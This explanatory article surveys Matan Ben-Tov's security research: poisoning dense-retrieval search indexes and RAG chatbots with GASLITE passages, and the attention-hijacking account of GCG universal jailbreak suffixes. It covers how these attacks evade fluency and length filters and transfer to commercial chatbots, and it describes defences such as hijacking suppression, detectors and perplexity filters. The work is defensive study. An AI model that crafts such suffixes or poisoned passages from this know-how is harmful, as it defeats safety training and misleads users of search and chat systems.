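# Matan Ben-Tov and the attention-hijacking account of universal jailbreak suffixes

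## Matan Ben-Tov's research and the text attacks it studies

Matan Ben-Tov is a doctoral student in computer science at Tel Aviv University who works on the security of language models. Much of his research concerns strings of text generated by an algorithm to make these models misbehave. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, his adviser Mahmood Sharif, and Mor Geva examine why some of these strings defeat a chatbot's safety training on many requests while others from the same algorithm work on hardly any. They argue that the effective strings dominate the information reaching the last few positions before the model's reply.

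Ben-Tov belongs to the PLUS (privacy, learning, usability and security) Group, which Sharif leads and which works largely on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a trained system fail. He worked as a software engineer during his bachelor's degree, and in mid-2026 he was interning at Google. He says he wants to understand what makes language-processing models vulnerable to certain attacks, how practical those attacks are, and what might weaken them.

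One of Ben-Tov's projects attacked neural networks that classify rows of a table rather than text. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) alters rows such as the measured features of a suspected phishing page. Each altered row must obey consistency rules mined from the data, so that a real page could plausibly have produced it. These rows fooled the classifier while satisfying the rules more often than those of earlier attacks, and with few changes per row.

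Researchers call an input of this kind an adversarial example. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Text can't be changed this gradually, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. To produce an optimised adversarial text, the attacker chooses a numerical score for the desired behaviour, and a program tries a long series of swaps, keeping those that improve the score. Trying every possible swap would take far too long, so most methods choose which ones to try using the model's gradient, a calculation of how small changes in the input would affect the score. Calculating the gradient requires the model's internal weights, which is known as white-box access. The score usually doesn't measure readability, so the resulting text tends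 to look like a string of unrelated words.

### Poisoning a search index

Ben-Tov's first large study of such texts dealt with search. Many search tools have stopped relying on keywords. Instead, an embedding model converts each passage in a collection into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The operator computes the passages' vectors once and stores them. When someone enters a query, the same model converts the query, and the software returns the passages whose vectors score highest against it. Some models score by the dot product:

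E(q) · E(p) = |E(q)| × |E(p)| × cos θ

Here E(q) and E(p) are the vectors of the query and the passage, the bars denote their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. Other models use only cos θ, which ignores length. Comparing vectors to find passages is called dense retrieval. Chatbots also use it in retrieval-augmented generation, where software finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the language model's prompt.

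The collections these tools search often include text that anyone can add or edit, such as Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and web pages. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) studied what an attacker could achieve by adding a handful of passages to the collection and changing nothing else. Their method, GASLITE, produces a passage that begins with the attacker's message verbatim, followed by text optimised to move the passage's vector closer to those of the targeted queries. If the attack works, people searching for the topic find the message among the first results, or a chatbot receives it as source material.

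The attacker in the study has the embedding model's weights but cannot alter the model or read the collection. This white-box access is plausible because many operators use openly available retrievers, and seven of the ten best-performing ones at the time were open. The attacker's knowledge of the queries varies by setting. In the easiest, the attacker knows the exact query. In the setting that Ben-Tov and Sharif consider closest to real search manipulation, the attacker knows only the topic and has a sample of queries about it. In the hardest, the attacker has a sample of queries on all topics and must produce passages that will surface whatever people search for.

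They tested nine retrievers, most with about 110 million parameters, on MSMARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million passages and half a million real search queries. For the topic setting, they picked eight subjects, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages. They used half of each subject's queries to craft the passages and the other half to measure success.

When the attacker knew the query, a single planted passage ranked first for all 50 queries tried, on all nine retrievers. Simply pasting the query into the passage already reached the top ten between 31% and 96% of the time, depending on the retriever, so this result is less striking than it sounds. The other settings are much harder, and pasting in sample queries mostly failed in them. The table gives Ben-Tov and Sharif's measurements of the share of held-out queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

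| Retriever | Scoring | Known topic, 1 passage | Known topic, 10 passages | Any topic, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
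| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

On six of the nine retrievers, ten passages, or roughly 0.0001% of the collection, were enough to reach the first ten results for most queries on the topic. Success rates varied notably between retrievers. A low rate could mean that the retriever was more resistant or that the search had failed to find good text, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated the success rate of an ideal vector that didn't have to correspond to any actual text. GASLITE achieved most of this ideal rate on every retriever, which suggests that the differences lie mainly in the retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried three newer embedding models. Two were about as susceptible as the average of the original nine, and the third, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella, was slightly less so.

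#### What went with susceptibility

The scoring rule is part of the explanation. Under a dot product, a longer vector scores higher at the same angle, so a passage with a very long vector can outrank genuine results on a wide range of queries. The crafted passages had unusually long vectors on the dot-product models, and the attack succeeded more on the models where the vectors grew longest. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable. The averages support this (79% for dot-product models against 52% for the others in the ten-passage column), but the two Contriever models account for much of the gap. ANCE and mMPNet also use the dot product, yet the attack succeeded less on both than on Arctic and E5, which do not. The paper leaves open why text can reach such lengths in Contriever and not in mMPNet.

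Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so an attacker cannot gain from a longer vector, but the shape of the embedding space seems to matter. If a model spread its vectors evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity near zero, on the order of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.04 for the 768 dimensions that most of these retrievers use. Random pairs of texts score well above that in E5 because its vectors crowd together, a property called anisotropy. This crowding allows one well-placed vector to lie close to many queries at once. MiniLM spreads its vectors more evenly, so an attacker presumably needs more passages to cover the same topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif offer this as a hypothesis and leave the cause to later work, which is right with so few models to compare. They suggest that training retrievers towards a more even space might deter attacks.

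The variety of the targeted queries also matters. On every retriever, a hundred passages aimed at all topics did worse than ten aimed at one topic, as the last column of the table shows. Training data may matter too. Contriever was the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MSMARCO, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that unfamiliar queries are easier to target. Much of the older research used Contriever as its test case, so it probably overstated the danger to retrievers in general.

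#### Filters and a working chatbot

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested two defences from earlier work, each with its threshold set so that no genuine passage would be lost. A fluency filter discards passages to which a language model assigns too low a probability, and a length filter discards passages whose vectors are longer than any genuine one. Both caught the standard GASLITE passages. The researchers then adapted the attack to each filter. On E5, the adapted passages got past the fluency filter with most of their success intact. The length filter worked much better on Contriever-MS, where adapted passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with 99.9% for the unfiltered attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif say an attacker can bypass both defences, but "bypass" overstates the result against the length filter, although older attacks achieve close to zero against it. They expect further tuning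 to improve on the 9.6% figure.

Real systems pose further obstacles because they cut documents into chunks and their users phrase questions as they please. To test whether the passages would still work under these conditions, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application that uses MiniLM for retrieval by default. They scattered the ten passages from their earlier experiment, each carrying a message disparaging Harry, through the first book and asked the chatbot 20 questions about him. For 13 of the questions, the three passages that the software gave the language model included a planted one, and seven of the answers turned negative. Similarity of subject alone does not explain this result, although several questions were close to the message because they asked about Harry's ego or legacy. When the researchers planted the message without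 the optimised text, the software retrieved it for only one question and no answer turned negative.

A second trial promoted an invented phone brand to people shopping for a phone. Ten optimised passages put the brand in E5's top ten results for 76% of held-out queries. The iPhone appeared about as often, but about 115,000 passages mention it or its maker. Ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top ten.

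### From search results to refusals

The same kind of search can target a chatbot directly. GASLITE and the best-known algorithm for doing this both build on HotFlip, a 2018 technique. Understanding the chatbot attack requires some idea of how a chatbot generates its first word.

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, then revises these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, updates the vector at each position by adding a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. The second then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token. Information moves between positions only through attention, and only forwards, so anything in a request that influences the first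 token of the answer must reach the final position through attention.

The final position holds a formatting token rather than any of the user's words. Chat software wraps each message in a fixed format that marks whose turn it is, and the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer are called chat template tokens. They are the same whatever the user asks.

Language models are first trained on enormous quantities of web text, some of it objectionable, and at that stage they will continue almost any text. Developers therefore train them further to decline harmful requests, which is called safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, mostly by inventing scenarios that misled the model, and each took much ingenuity.

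Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and uses a model's gradients to search for a jailbreak suffix, a string added after the request. It selects suffixes based on how likely they make an agreeing opening, not on the rest of the answer. This is enough because a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to supply what was requested. Zou and colleagues describe the opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode".

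With this method they got Vicuna, an open model of the time, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. The work drew attention because suffixes developed on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. Success rates reached up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Those systems are now obsolete and the researchers warned the companies before publishing, so the figures are only of historical interest. The team had not set out to attack commercial products. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang decided to try ChatGPT while he and his colleagues were discussing their results on an open model from Meta. One of those colleagues, Matt Fredrikson, defended the work by saying that a strong defence often starts with knowing how to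 carry out the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif give a similar reason for releasing GASLITE, and add that users of embedding-based search should know its limits.

### One request, many successes

Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix against many requests at once so that it would work on any request. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) report the prevailing belief that optimised attacks, unlike hand-written ones, are specific to the sample the attacker optimised them for.

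The belief is at best half true, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found when they tried such suffixes on requests that had played no part in the search. They call the measure universality: the share of a fixed set of harmful instructions on which one suffix succeeds. Their test set has 741 instructions, from two collections of 520 and 221, so the universality of a suffix s is

U(s) = (number of instructions on which s succeeds) / 741

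Most of the suffixes scored above 2%, meaning they worked on at least 15 instructions. The strongest scored between 20% and 60%, or about 150 to 445 instructions. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, since published in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, starts from this variation. Each suffix came from a GCG search that scored it on a single request, so the search did not select for suffixes that worked on others. It still produced some that worked on hundreds of instructions, along with many that barely worked beyond the original request.

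## How a jailbreak suffix takes over the tokens before the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif wanted to find out what separates the widely effective suffixes from the rest, so they traced how information from a suffix reaches the model's answer. They posted a preprint in June 2025 and revised it that December. The journal version appeared in 2026, and they presented the work that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in San Diego.

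Most of the experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google, with checks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The June 2025 version, whose figures appear below, covers only these three. The revision seems to have added the 0.5-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, since *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database of model vulnerabilities, lists them alongside the original three. The 32-billion-parameter model is a useful addition because the original three have at most eight billion parameters.

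The team collected about 1,200 suffixes from 300 GCG searches, keeping strings from intermediate steps as well as the final ones. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, they used the StrongReject classifier, a language model trained to grade how much an answer helps with a forbidden request. An answer that starts by agreeing but then becomes a refusal or nonsense should therefore count as a failure.

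### Blocking and copying the suffix's influence

A suffix can influence the answer by two routes. Attention can carry information from the suffix into the chat template tokens, whose vectors then shape the answer. It can also carry information directly from the suffix to each answer token as the model writes it.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif reran 1,000 successful jailbreaks while preventing attention from carrying information from the suffix to the chat template tokens. Nearly all of the jailbreaks failed, so those that failed depend on this route.

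Much of this result follows from how the model works, though, because closing the route in every layer stops anything in the suffix from reaching the position that produces the first token of the answer. The model therefore begins its answer almost as if the user had sent the request without the suffix, and it would usually refuse that request.

In a more informative variant of the test, the researchers blocked the same route but started the answer themselves with an agreeing phrase, then let the model continue. Attention could still carry information directly from the suffix to the rest of the answer. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. The information passing through the chat template tokens must therefore do more than produce an agreeable first few words, even though GCG selects suffixes only for those words. The jailbreaks that survived are harder to interpret,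 because the agreeing opening may have been enough without the suffix in some cases.

Blocking also puts the model in a state that never arose during training, so a jailbreak might fail because the intervention has damaged the model's ability to answer. The attention weights on the available tokens add up to one, so in the usual form of this test, blocking the suffix shifts its weight onto the other tokens, including the harmful request. A jailbreak might then fail because the chat template tokens receive less from the suffix, more from the request, or both.

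The team's copying experiment largely avoids the worry about damage, since a damaged model is unlikely to turn a refusal into a useful answer. The researchers assembled 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure. They reran each failed attack, replacing the attention outputs (the mixtures that attention adds) at the chat template tokens with those from the successful attack. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so the copied outputs were usually enough to produce a jailbreak even though the prompt still contained the ineffective suffix.

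Here too, the model's design guarantees part of the result. The chat template tokens are the same in both prompts, so copying their attention outputs in every layer would reproduce the successful attack's vectors at those positions, and therefore the first token of the answer. The rest of the answer was not guaranteed, because the model could still attend to the failed prompt at every later step, but it usually continued to comply.

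Copying an attention output doesn't show that the suffix's part of it made the difference, because the output mixes information from the whole prompt. Blocking does single out the suffix, so the two experiments together are strong evidence that suffixes work mainly through the chat template tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* calls this mechanism "shallow" because it depends on the few tokens immediately before the answer.

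### Measuring dominance

These experiments explain how a successful suffix takes effect, but not why one suffix works on hundreds of instructions and another on only a handful. To investigate this, the researchers measured how much of the information reaching the last token before the answer comes from the suffix. Their measure, the dominance score, relies on an attention output being a sum.

In each layer, attention consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current position. It multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix, scales the result by the token's weight, and adds up the results. The total contribution of token j to the last position before the answer is

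c(j) = Σₕ a(h, j) × W(h) x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector of token j as it enters the attention step, a(h, j) is the weight that head h gives it, W(h) is that head's matrix, and the sum runs over the heads. Adding the contributions of all the tokens gives the attention output, y. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the tokens can be grouped by the part of the prompt they belong to:

y = c(suffix) + c(instruction) + c(rest)

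Taking the dot product of both sides with y, and dividing by the squared length of y, gives

1 = [c(suffix) · y + c(instruction) · y + c(rest) · y] / |y|²

The dominance score of a part S is its term in this sum:

D(S) = c(S) · y / |y|²

The score measures how far a part's contribution extends along the direction of the final output, as a fraction of that output's length. The scores of all the parts add up to one.

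Real models use vectors with thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that the suffix contributes (3, 0), the instruction (0, 1) and everything else (1, 1). The output is their sum, (4, 2), whose squared length is 4² + 2² = 20. The scores are then:

- Suffix: (3 × 4 + 0 × 2) / 20 = 0.6
- Instruction: (0 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.1
- Rest: (1 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.3

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute very little if its vector is short after multiplication by the head's matrix, so the weights alone would be a simpler but less reliable measure. The lengths of the contributions would not work either, because contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. If the instruction in the example contributed (−1, 0) instead, it would cancel part of the suffix's contribution. The output would be (3, 1), and the scores would be 0.9 for the suffix,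 −0.3 for the instruction and 0.4 for the rest. The scores still add up to one, but they are shares only in a loose sense because they can be negative.

The score is an imperfect guide to what affects the answer. In the original example, the instruction scores only 0.1 but supplies half of the output's second number. If the decision to refuse depended on that number, the instruction would matter far more than its score suggests. A part with a high score accounts for most of the output, but later layers may not use that portion.

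The score can also credit the suffix with information that originated in the request. The suffix comes after the request, so by the later layers its vectors can contain information that attention has copied from the request. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the suffix has displaced 60% of the model's information about the request. The model also doesn't need the whole request at the last position, because it can attend to the user's message while writing the answer. This is presumably how it can stop representing a request as harmful and still answer it.

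#### Optimised suffixes compared with other text

To check whether GCG suffixes are unusual, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif compared six types of suffix on 30 harmful instructions. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other types, which included hand-written jailbreaks. Being last in the user's message can't account for the gap, because all six types were in that position. Length is unlikely to explain the difference from hand-written jailbreaks, which are usually much longer than optimised suffixes.

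The team calls it hijacking when one part of the prompt has a far higher dominance score than the others. They also found that the instruction's score was suppressed, which fits their account but is only partly a separate finding. The scores add up to one, so when the suffix's score rises, the total for everything else has to fall. That drop could have come entirely from other parts of the prompt, but the team measured a drop in the instruction's score too. According to *Literature Review*, an outside reader's commentary on the work, the suppression begins in the early layers.

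### Do stronger hijackers work on more requests?

The contrast between GCG suffixes and other text does not explain why some GCG suffixes are much more universal than others, because they all come from the same kind of search. The researchers therefore calculated each suffix's hijacking strength by averaging its dominance score in a given layer over several harmful instructions, and compared that strength with the suffix's universality.

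The Spearman correlation between hijacking strength and universality was 0.55 for 350 suffixes in layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, and 0.62 for 100 suffixes in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if both measures rank the suffixes in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With roughly normal data, a correlation of 0.55 means that in about seven of ten randomly chosen pairs, the suffix that hijacks more strongly is also the more universal one.

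The correlation between a suffix's universality and its hijacking strength persisted when the researchers looked separately at attempts the model refused. A suffix that works on many requests therefore tends to dominate the last position even on requests where it fails, so dominance alone doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. The separate check matters because a universal suffix, by definition, tends to succeed on the instructions used to measure its hijacking strength. If successful attacks had higher dominance scores than failed ones, that alone could produce a correlation.

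The correlation of 0.55 is moderate. *Literature Review* points out that it accounts for only about 30% of the variance (strictly, of the variance in the rankings). Other measurable properties also correlate with a suffix's success. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that suffixes transfer better when they push the model's activations further from the refusal direction, whose strength tracks whether the model refuses. Hijacking strength may overlap with this property or add to it.

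The choice of layer could make the correlation look stronger than it is. The researchers reported whichever of Gemma2-2B's 26 layers showed the closest relationship, and the highest of 26 correlations will tend to be high even if the differences between layers are mostly noise. To guard against this, they chose the layer using 10 instructions and checked it on 20 others. This rules out a layer that happened to suit the first 10 instructions, but it helps less against an accident in the sample of suffixes, because new instructions don't provide new suffixes. The chosen layer is about three-quarters of the way through both Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. Such similar depths would be unlikely if the differences between layers were pure noise.

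The suffixes are also not independent. The collection averages four suffixes per search, and those from the same search can share much of their text. Two near-copies will have similar hijacking strength and similar universality, so the second adds little evidence. If all 350 suffixes were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.47 to 0.62. If they came in groups of four near-copies, there would be only about 88 independent cases, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.38 to 0.68, though a real relationship would still be likely.

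#### From correlation to cause

When the researchers rewarded hijacking during the search for suffixes, average universality rose on all three models, for example from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B. This is the best evidence against the possibility that some third property of a suffix produces both hijacking and universality. It also makes it much harder to dismiss hijacking as a side effect of universality. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the altered search produces different suffixes, which may differ from the originals in more than their hijacking strength.

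*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a separate paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, supports a causal role more directly because it changes a suffix's influence without replacing the suffix. Weakening the influence of suffix tokens that receive a disproportionate amount of attention reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening their influence increased it. This fits well with Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's result but doesn't directly replicate it, since a token can receive a lot of attention without having a high dominance score.

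It is less clear why dominating the last position should help a suffix work on requests that were not used in the search. *Literature Review* considers this the main question that the work leaves inadequately addressed. Part of the answer may be that the suffix and the chat template tokens stay the same when the request changes. The more of the final output that comes from the suffix, the less that output should vary with the request, so a suffix that produces compliance once should tend to produce it again.

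Suppose, as a simplification, that a model complies whenever a certain quantity at the last position is above zero, and that harmful requests contribute between −1 and −5 to it. A suffix that contributes 3 will succeed only on the milder requests, while one that contributes 6 will succeed on all of them. The larger contribution will usually also mean a higher dominance score. But a suffix could also score high by contributing heavily to some other quantity that has no bearing on refusal, and then it wouldn't make the model comply. If real models behave at all like this, hijacking strength should predict universality only imperfectly, which is consistent with the moderate correlations on Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

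## Weakening or detecting the suffix's influence

If an optimised suffix works by dominating the last few positions before the answer, weakening its contributions there should restore the refusal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif used this idea to build a defence they call hijacking suppression in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*.

### Shrinking the strongest contributions

In the blocking experiment, the researchers knew where each suffix began. The operator of a chatbot doesn't know whether a message contains a suffix at all. Hijacking suppression therefore treats every token of the user's message alike:

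1. While the model processes the prompt, the software takes all the contributions that attention carries from the user's message to the chat template tokens.
2. It ranks them by attention weight and selects the top 1%.
3. It multiplies the selected contributions by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged.
4. The model then generates its answer as usual.

Each head in each layer makes its own contributions. Gemma2-2B has 26 layers of eight heads, and five chat template tokens follow the user's message, so a 40-token message produces 40 × 5 × 8 × 26 = 41,600 contributions, of which the software would shrink 416. If the message ends in an optimised suffix, many of the 416 should come from it, because the template tokens attend to such suffixes unusually strongly. The ranking finds the suffix without anyone marking where it starts. The method also needs no training, because it applies a fixed rule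 with two settings (1% and 0.1) and doesn't change the model's weights.

The two-number example from the explanation of the dominance score shows the effect. There the suffix contributed (3, 0), the instruction (0, 1) and everything else (1, 1), and the suffix scored 0.6. Suppose that the selected contributions happen to be exactly the suffix's. Multiplying them by 0.1 leaves (0.3, 0), so the output becomes (1.3, 2), with a squared length of 1.3² + 2² = 5.69. The new scores are:

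- Suffix: (0.3 × 1.3 + 0 × 2) / 5.69 ≈ 0.07
- Instruction: (0 × 1.3 + 1 × 2) / 5.69 ≈ 0.35
- Rest: (1 × 1.3 + 1 × 2) / 5.69 ≈ 0.58

The instruction still contributes (0, 1), and its score rises only because the total attention output has shrunk. In some models its effect grows too. Gemma2 rescales each attention output to a roughly standard length before adding it to the vector at that position. The instruction's contribution was 22% as long as the old output and is 42% as long as the new one, so after rescaling it is nearly twice as long as before.

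A real prompt won't divide so cleanly. The rule selects by attention weight, which is a less reliable guide than the dominance score, so some of the 1% it selects will come from tokens that hardly matter. Some may also come from the harmful request itself, and shrinking those contributions would remove information the model needs in order to refuse.

### How well it worked, and what it cost

The researchers tested the defence on 1,500 prompts for each of their three original models. They chose the prompts so that 60% were successful jailbreaks at the start, and this figure therefore does not measure how often GCG suffixes succeed in general.

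| Model | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9.3% | 6.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16.3% | 3.7 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 23.7% | 2.5 times |

The text of the June 2025 version gives a reduction of up to ten times, but the largest in its table is 6.5 times. Still, a simple rule that alters one contribution in a hundred stopped most of the jailbreaks on every model. At most 16% of the original successes survived on Gemma2-2B, 27% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40% on Llama-3.1-8B. The true shares could be lower, because some of the remaining successes may be prompts that had failed before. The defence did worst on the largest model, but three models from three companies are too few to tell whether size is the reason.

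Part of the drop may have little to do with hijacking, because optimised suffixes are fragile and many kinds of small disturbance can break them. The natural comparison would be to shrink a random 1% of the contributions. Only the difference between the two results would be due to choosing the strongest ones. The attenuation experiment in *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* makes it likely that this choice matters, but it used a different intervention.

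The defence also acts on harmless messages, because it always shrinks the top 1% of the list, whether or not there is a suffix. The researchers measured the damage with two standard tests of ability. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry, scores fell by at most one point. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model, they fell by at most 2.2 points.

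These losses are small, but neither test covers the uses that the defence is most likely to harm. Answering a question about one figure in a long contract may depend on a few strong contributions, which are the ones the rule weakens. The model can still attend to the contract directly while writing its answer, which should limit the harm. The two tests also contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model that receives less detail from the message might refuse more of these, and an operator would want to know that before switching the defence on.

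The extra computation should be modest because the model processes the chat template tokens once, before it starts to answer, and the software doesn't have to intervene again at each new word. The main inconvenience is that the fastest implementations of attention never store the individual weights, so an operator who uses one would have to calculate them separately for these few positions.

### Detecting a hijack instead

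An operator could also use the dominance score to detect attacks without changing the model. Promptfoo's entry on the work, which appears to describe the revised paper, outlines such a detector. To calibrate it, the operator measures dominance scores on ordinary prompts and on prompts with adversarial suffixes, then keeps the roughly 2% of attention heads where the two groups differ most. For each new message, the software calculates how much of those heads' output at the chat template tokens comes from the user's message, and blocks the message if the score is too high.

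The detector scores the whole message, so it doesn't require locating the start of a suffix either. In the two-number example, the suffix and the instruction together scored 0.7. Without the suffix, and with nothing else changed, the output would be (1, 2) and the instruction alone would score 0.4. A threshold of 0.55, for example, would separate the two messages.

Gemma2-2B has 208 heads, so 2% would be about four. Picking the best four of 208 risks the same problem as picking the best of 26 layers, so the operator would have to check the chosen heads on new suffixes, preferably from searches not used in the calibration. The choice of ordinary prompts also matters, because a long harmless message might account for more of the output than a short one, and a detector calibrated only on short questions could then flag long harmless messages as attacks.

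Promptfoo's entry gives no error rates, and a detector is hard to judge without them. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an optimised suffix, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 suffixes and block about 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Suppression avoids this problem because it doesn't classify or block messages. But it also doesn't alert the operator to attacks, whereas a detector lets the operator investigate accounts that trigger it repeatedly.

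### Attackers who adapt

The greatest uncertainty about hijacking suppression is how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it. The June 2025 tests used fixed suffixes found by searches against undefended models. An attacker could run a new search against a defended model and keep any suffixes that still work.

Ben-Tov and Sharif had tested two filters this way in their work on search engines, and only the filter on vector length held up well. The June 2025 version has no such test for hijacking suppression, and Promptfoo's entry mentions none.

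There is some reason to think the defence would hold up like the length filter, which took away the long vectors that the planted passages relied on. Suffixes may rely on hijacking in the same way. If the defence forces attackers to find suffixes that hijack less, and these tend to work on fewer requests, it would at least make universal suffixes harder to find.

But the correlation between hijacking strength and universality is only moderate, and it was measured on suffixes that had not been selected for weak hijacking. A search that rewarded both universality and resistance to the defence might find suffixes that are rare in the original collection. The rule also depends on a suffix concentrating its influence in a few strong contributions, which GCG suffixes appear to do when the search doesn't penalise it. Until someone runs the adaptive test, the success rates in the table are best read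 as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

Anyone with their own copy of an open model can turn the defence off, so it can protect only models that a provider runs for others. The provider must also have access to the model's internals, which a company that builds its product on another company's model usually lacks. If the provider hosts an open model, attackers can download the same weights and develop suffixes against the defended version, whereas with a closed model they would have to develop suffixes on another model and hope that these transfer.

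#### Jailbreaks that don't hijack

An attacker can also avoid optimised suffixes. Hand-written jailbreaks had much lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes in the team's comparison, so the dominance-based detector would probably miss many of them. The software would still shrink the strongest 1% of contributions from such a prompt, but there is no particular reason to think those contributions cause the jailbreak.

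Even optimised text can evade attention-based detection if it comes before the request. Promptfoo's *Token Position Jailbreak*, a summary of later research on five open chat models, reports that adversarial prefixes often receive little attention in the deeper layers and still succeed. It advises against relying only on attention in those layers to detect attacks.

A likely reason prefixes behave differently is that information in the model moves only forwards. A suffix can't change the vectors of the request before it, so it can only affect later tokens. A prefix can change the request's vectors, which can then carry the effect to the chat template tokens. Neither the ranking nor the dominance score would necessarily attribute that effect to the prefix. Suppression covers the whole message, so it may still help against some prefixes, but results on suffixes are a poor guide to how much.

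A detector could instead look inside the model for signs that a request is harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) gives evidence that jailbreaks suppress particular attention heads but leave other safety-related heads active. The paper's detector uses the heads that stay active and, like hijacking suppression, requires no training. In principle it could catch a hand-written jailbreak that doesn't hijack attention, because it depends on the request's harmfulness rather than how the attacker disguised it. An attacker who knew which heads it uses could try to suppress those too, so the same question about adaptation applies.

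### Filters outside the model

The cheapest alternative is a perplexity filter, which is the chatbot equivalent of the fluency filter that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on search engines. It scores how unpredictable a message of n tokens is to a language model, often a small one:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If the language model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, whereas a typical GCG suffix has very high perplexity, so the operator rejects any message above a threshold. This filter requires no access to the chatbot's internals, but it does little against readable jailbreaks and can reject innocent but unusual text, such as computer code or text in a rare language.

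The case for hijacking suppression has a gap, because the June 2025 tests used GCG suffixes, most of which a perplexity filter should already catch. Suppression would be more valuable if it also stopped optimised suffixes that read like normal text. It might, because it responds to a suffix's effect inside the model rather than its appearance, but it would have to work well on those suffixes to justify the trouble of changing how the model runs.

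AI companies also use classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise forbidden content. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, and uses them to check both the user's messages and the model's answers. In January 2026 it described a newer version that first checks the main model's internal activations, which takes little compute, and then passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. A defence that reads a model's internals is therefore practical for a company that runs its own model.

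Unlike hijacking suppression or a perplexity filter, a classifier that checks the model's answer doesn't depend on any theory of how the jailbreak worked, because dangerous instructions are still dangerous whether the user obtained them with an optimised suffix, a prefix or an invented story. However, the classifier has to be trained for each kind of forbidden content, and attackers can try to fool it, for instance by asking for the answer in code. Hijacking suppression acts earlier, by making the model more likely to refuse, so an operator could use it alongside such classifiers to leave them fewer harmful answers to catch.

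## How the finding fits other explanations of jailbreaks

Hijacking suppression weakens strong contributions but doesn't show what they change inside the model. Other researchers had instead begun by asking what makes a model refuse. Two ideas from 2024 shaped that work, one about where refusal comes from and one about how little of the answer safety training affects.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded its vectors at the chat template tokens, and subtracted one average from the other:

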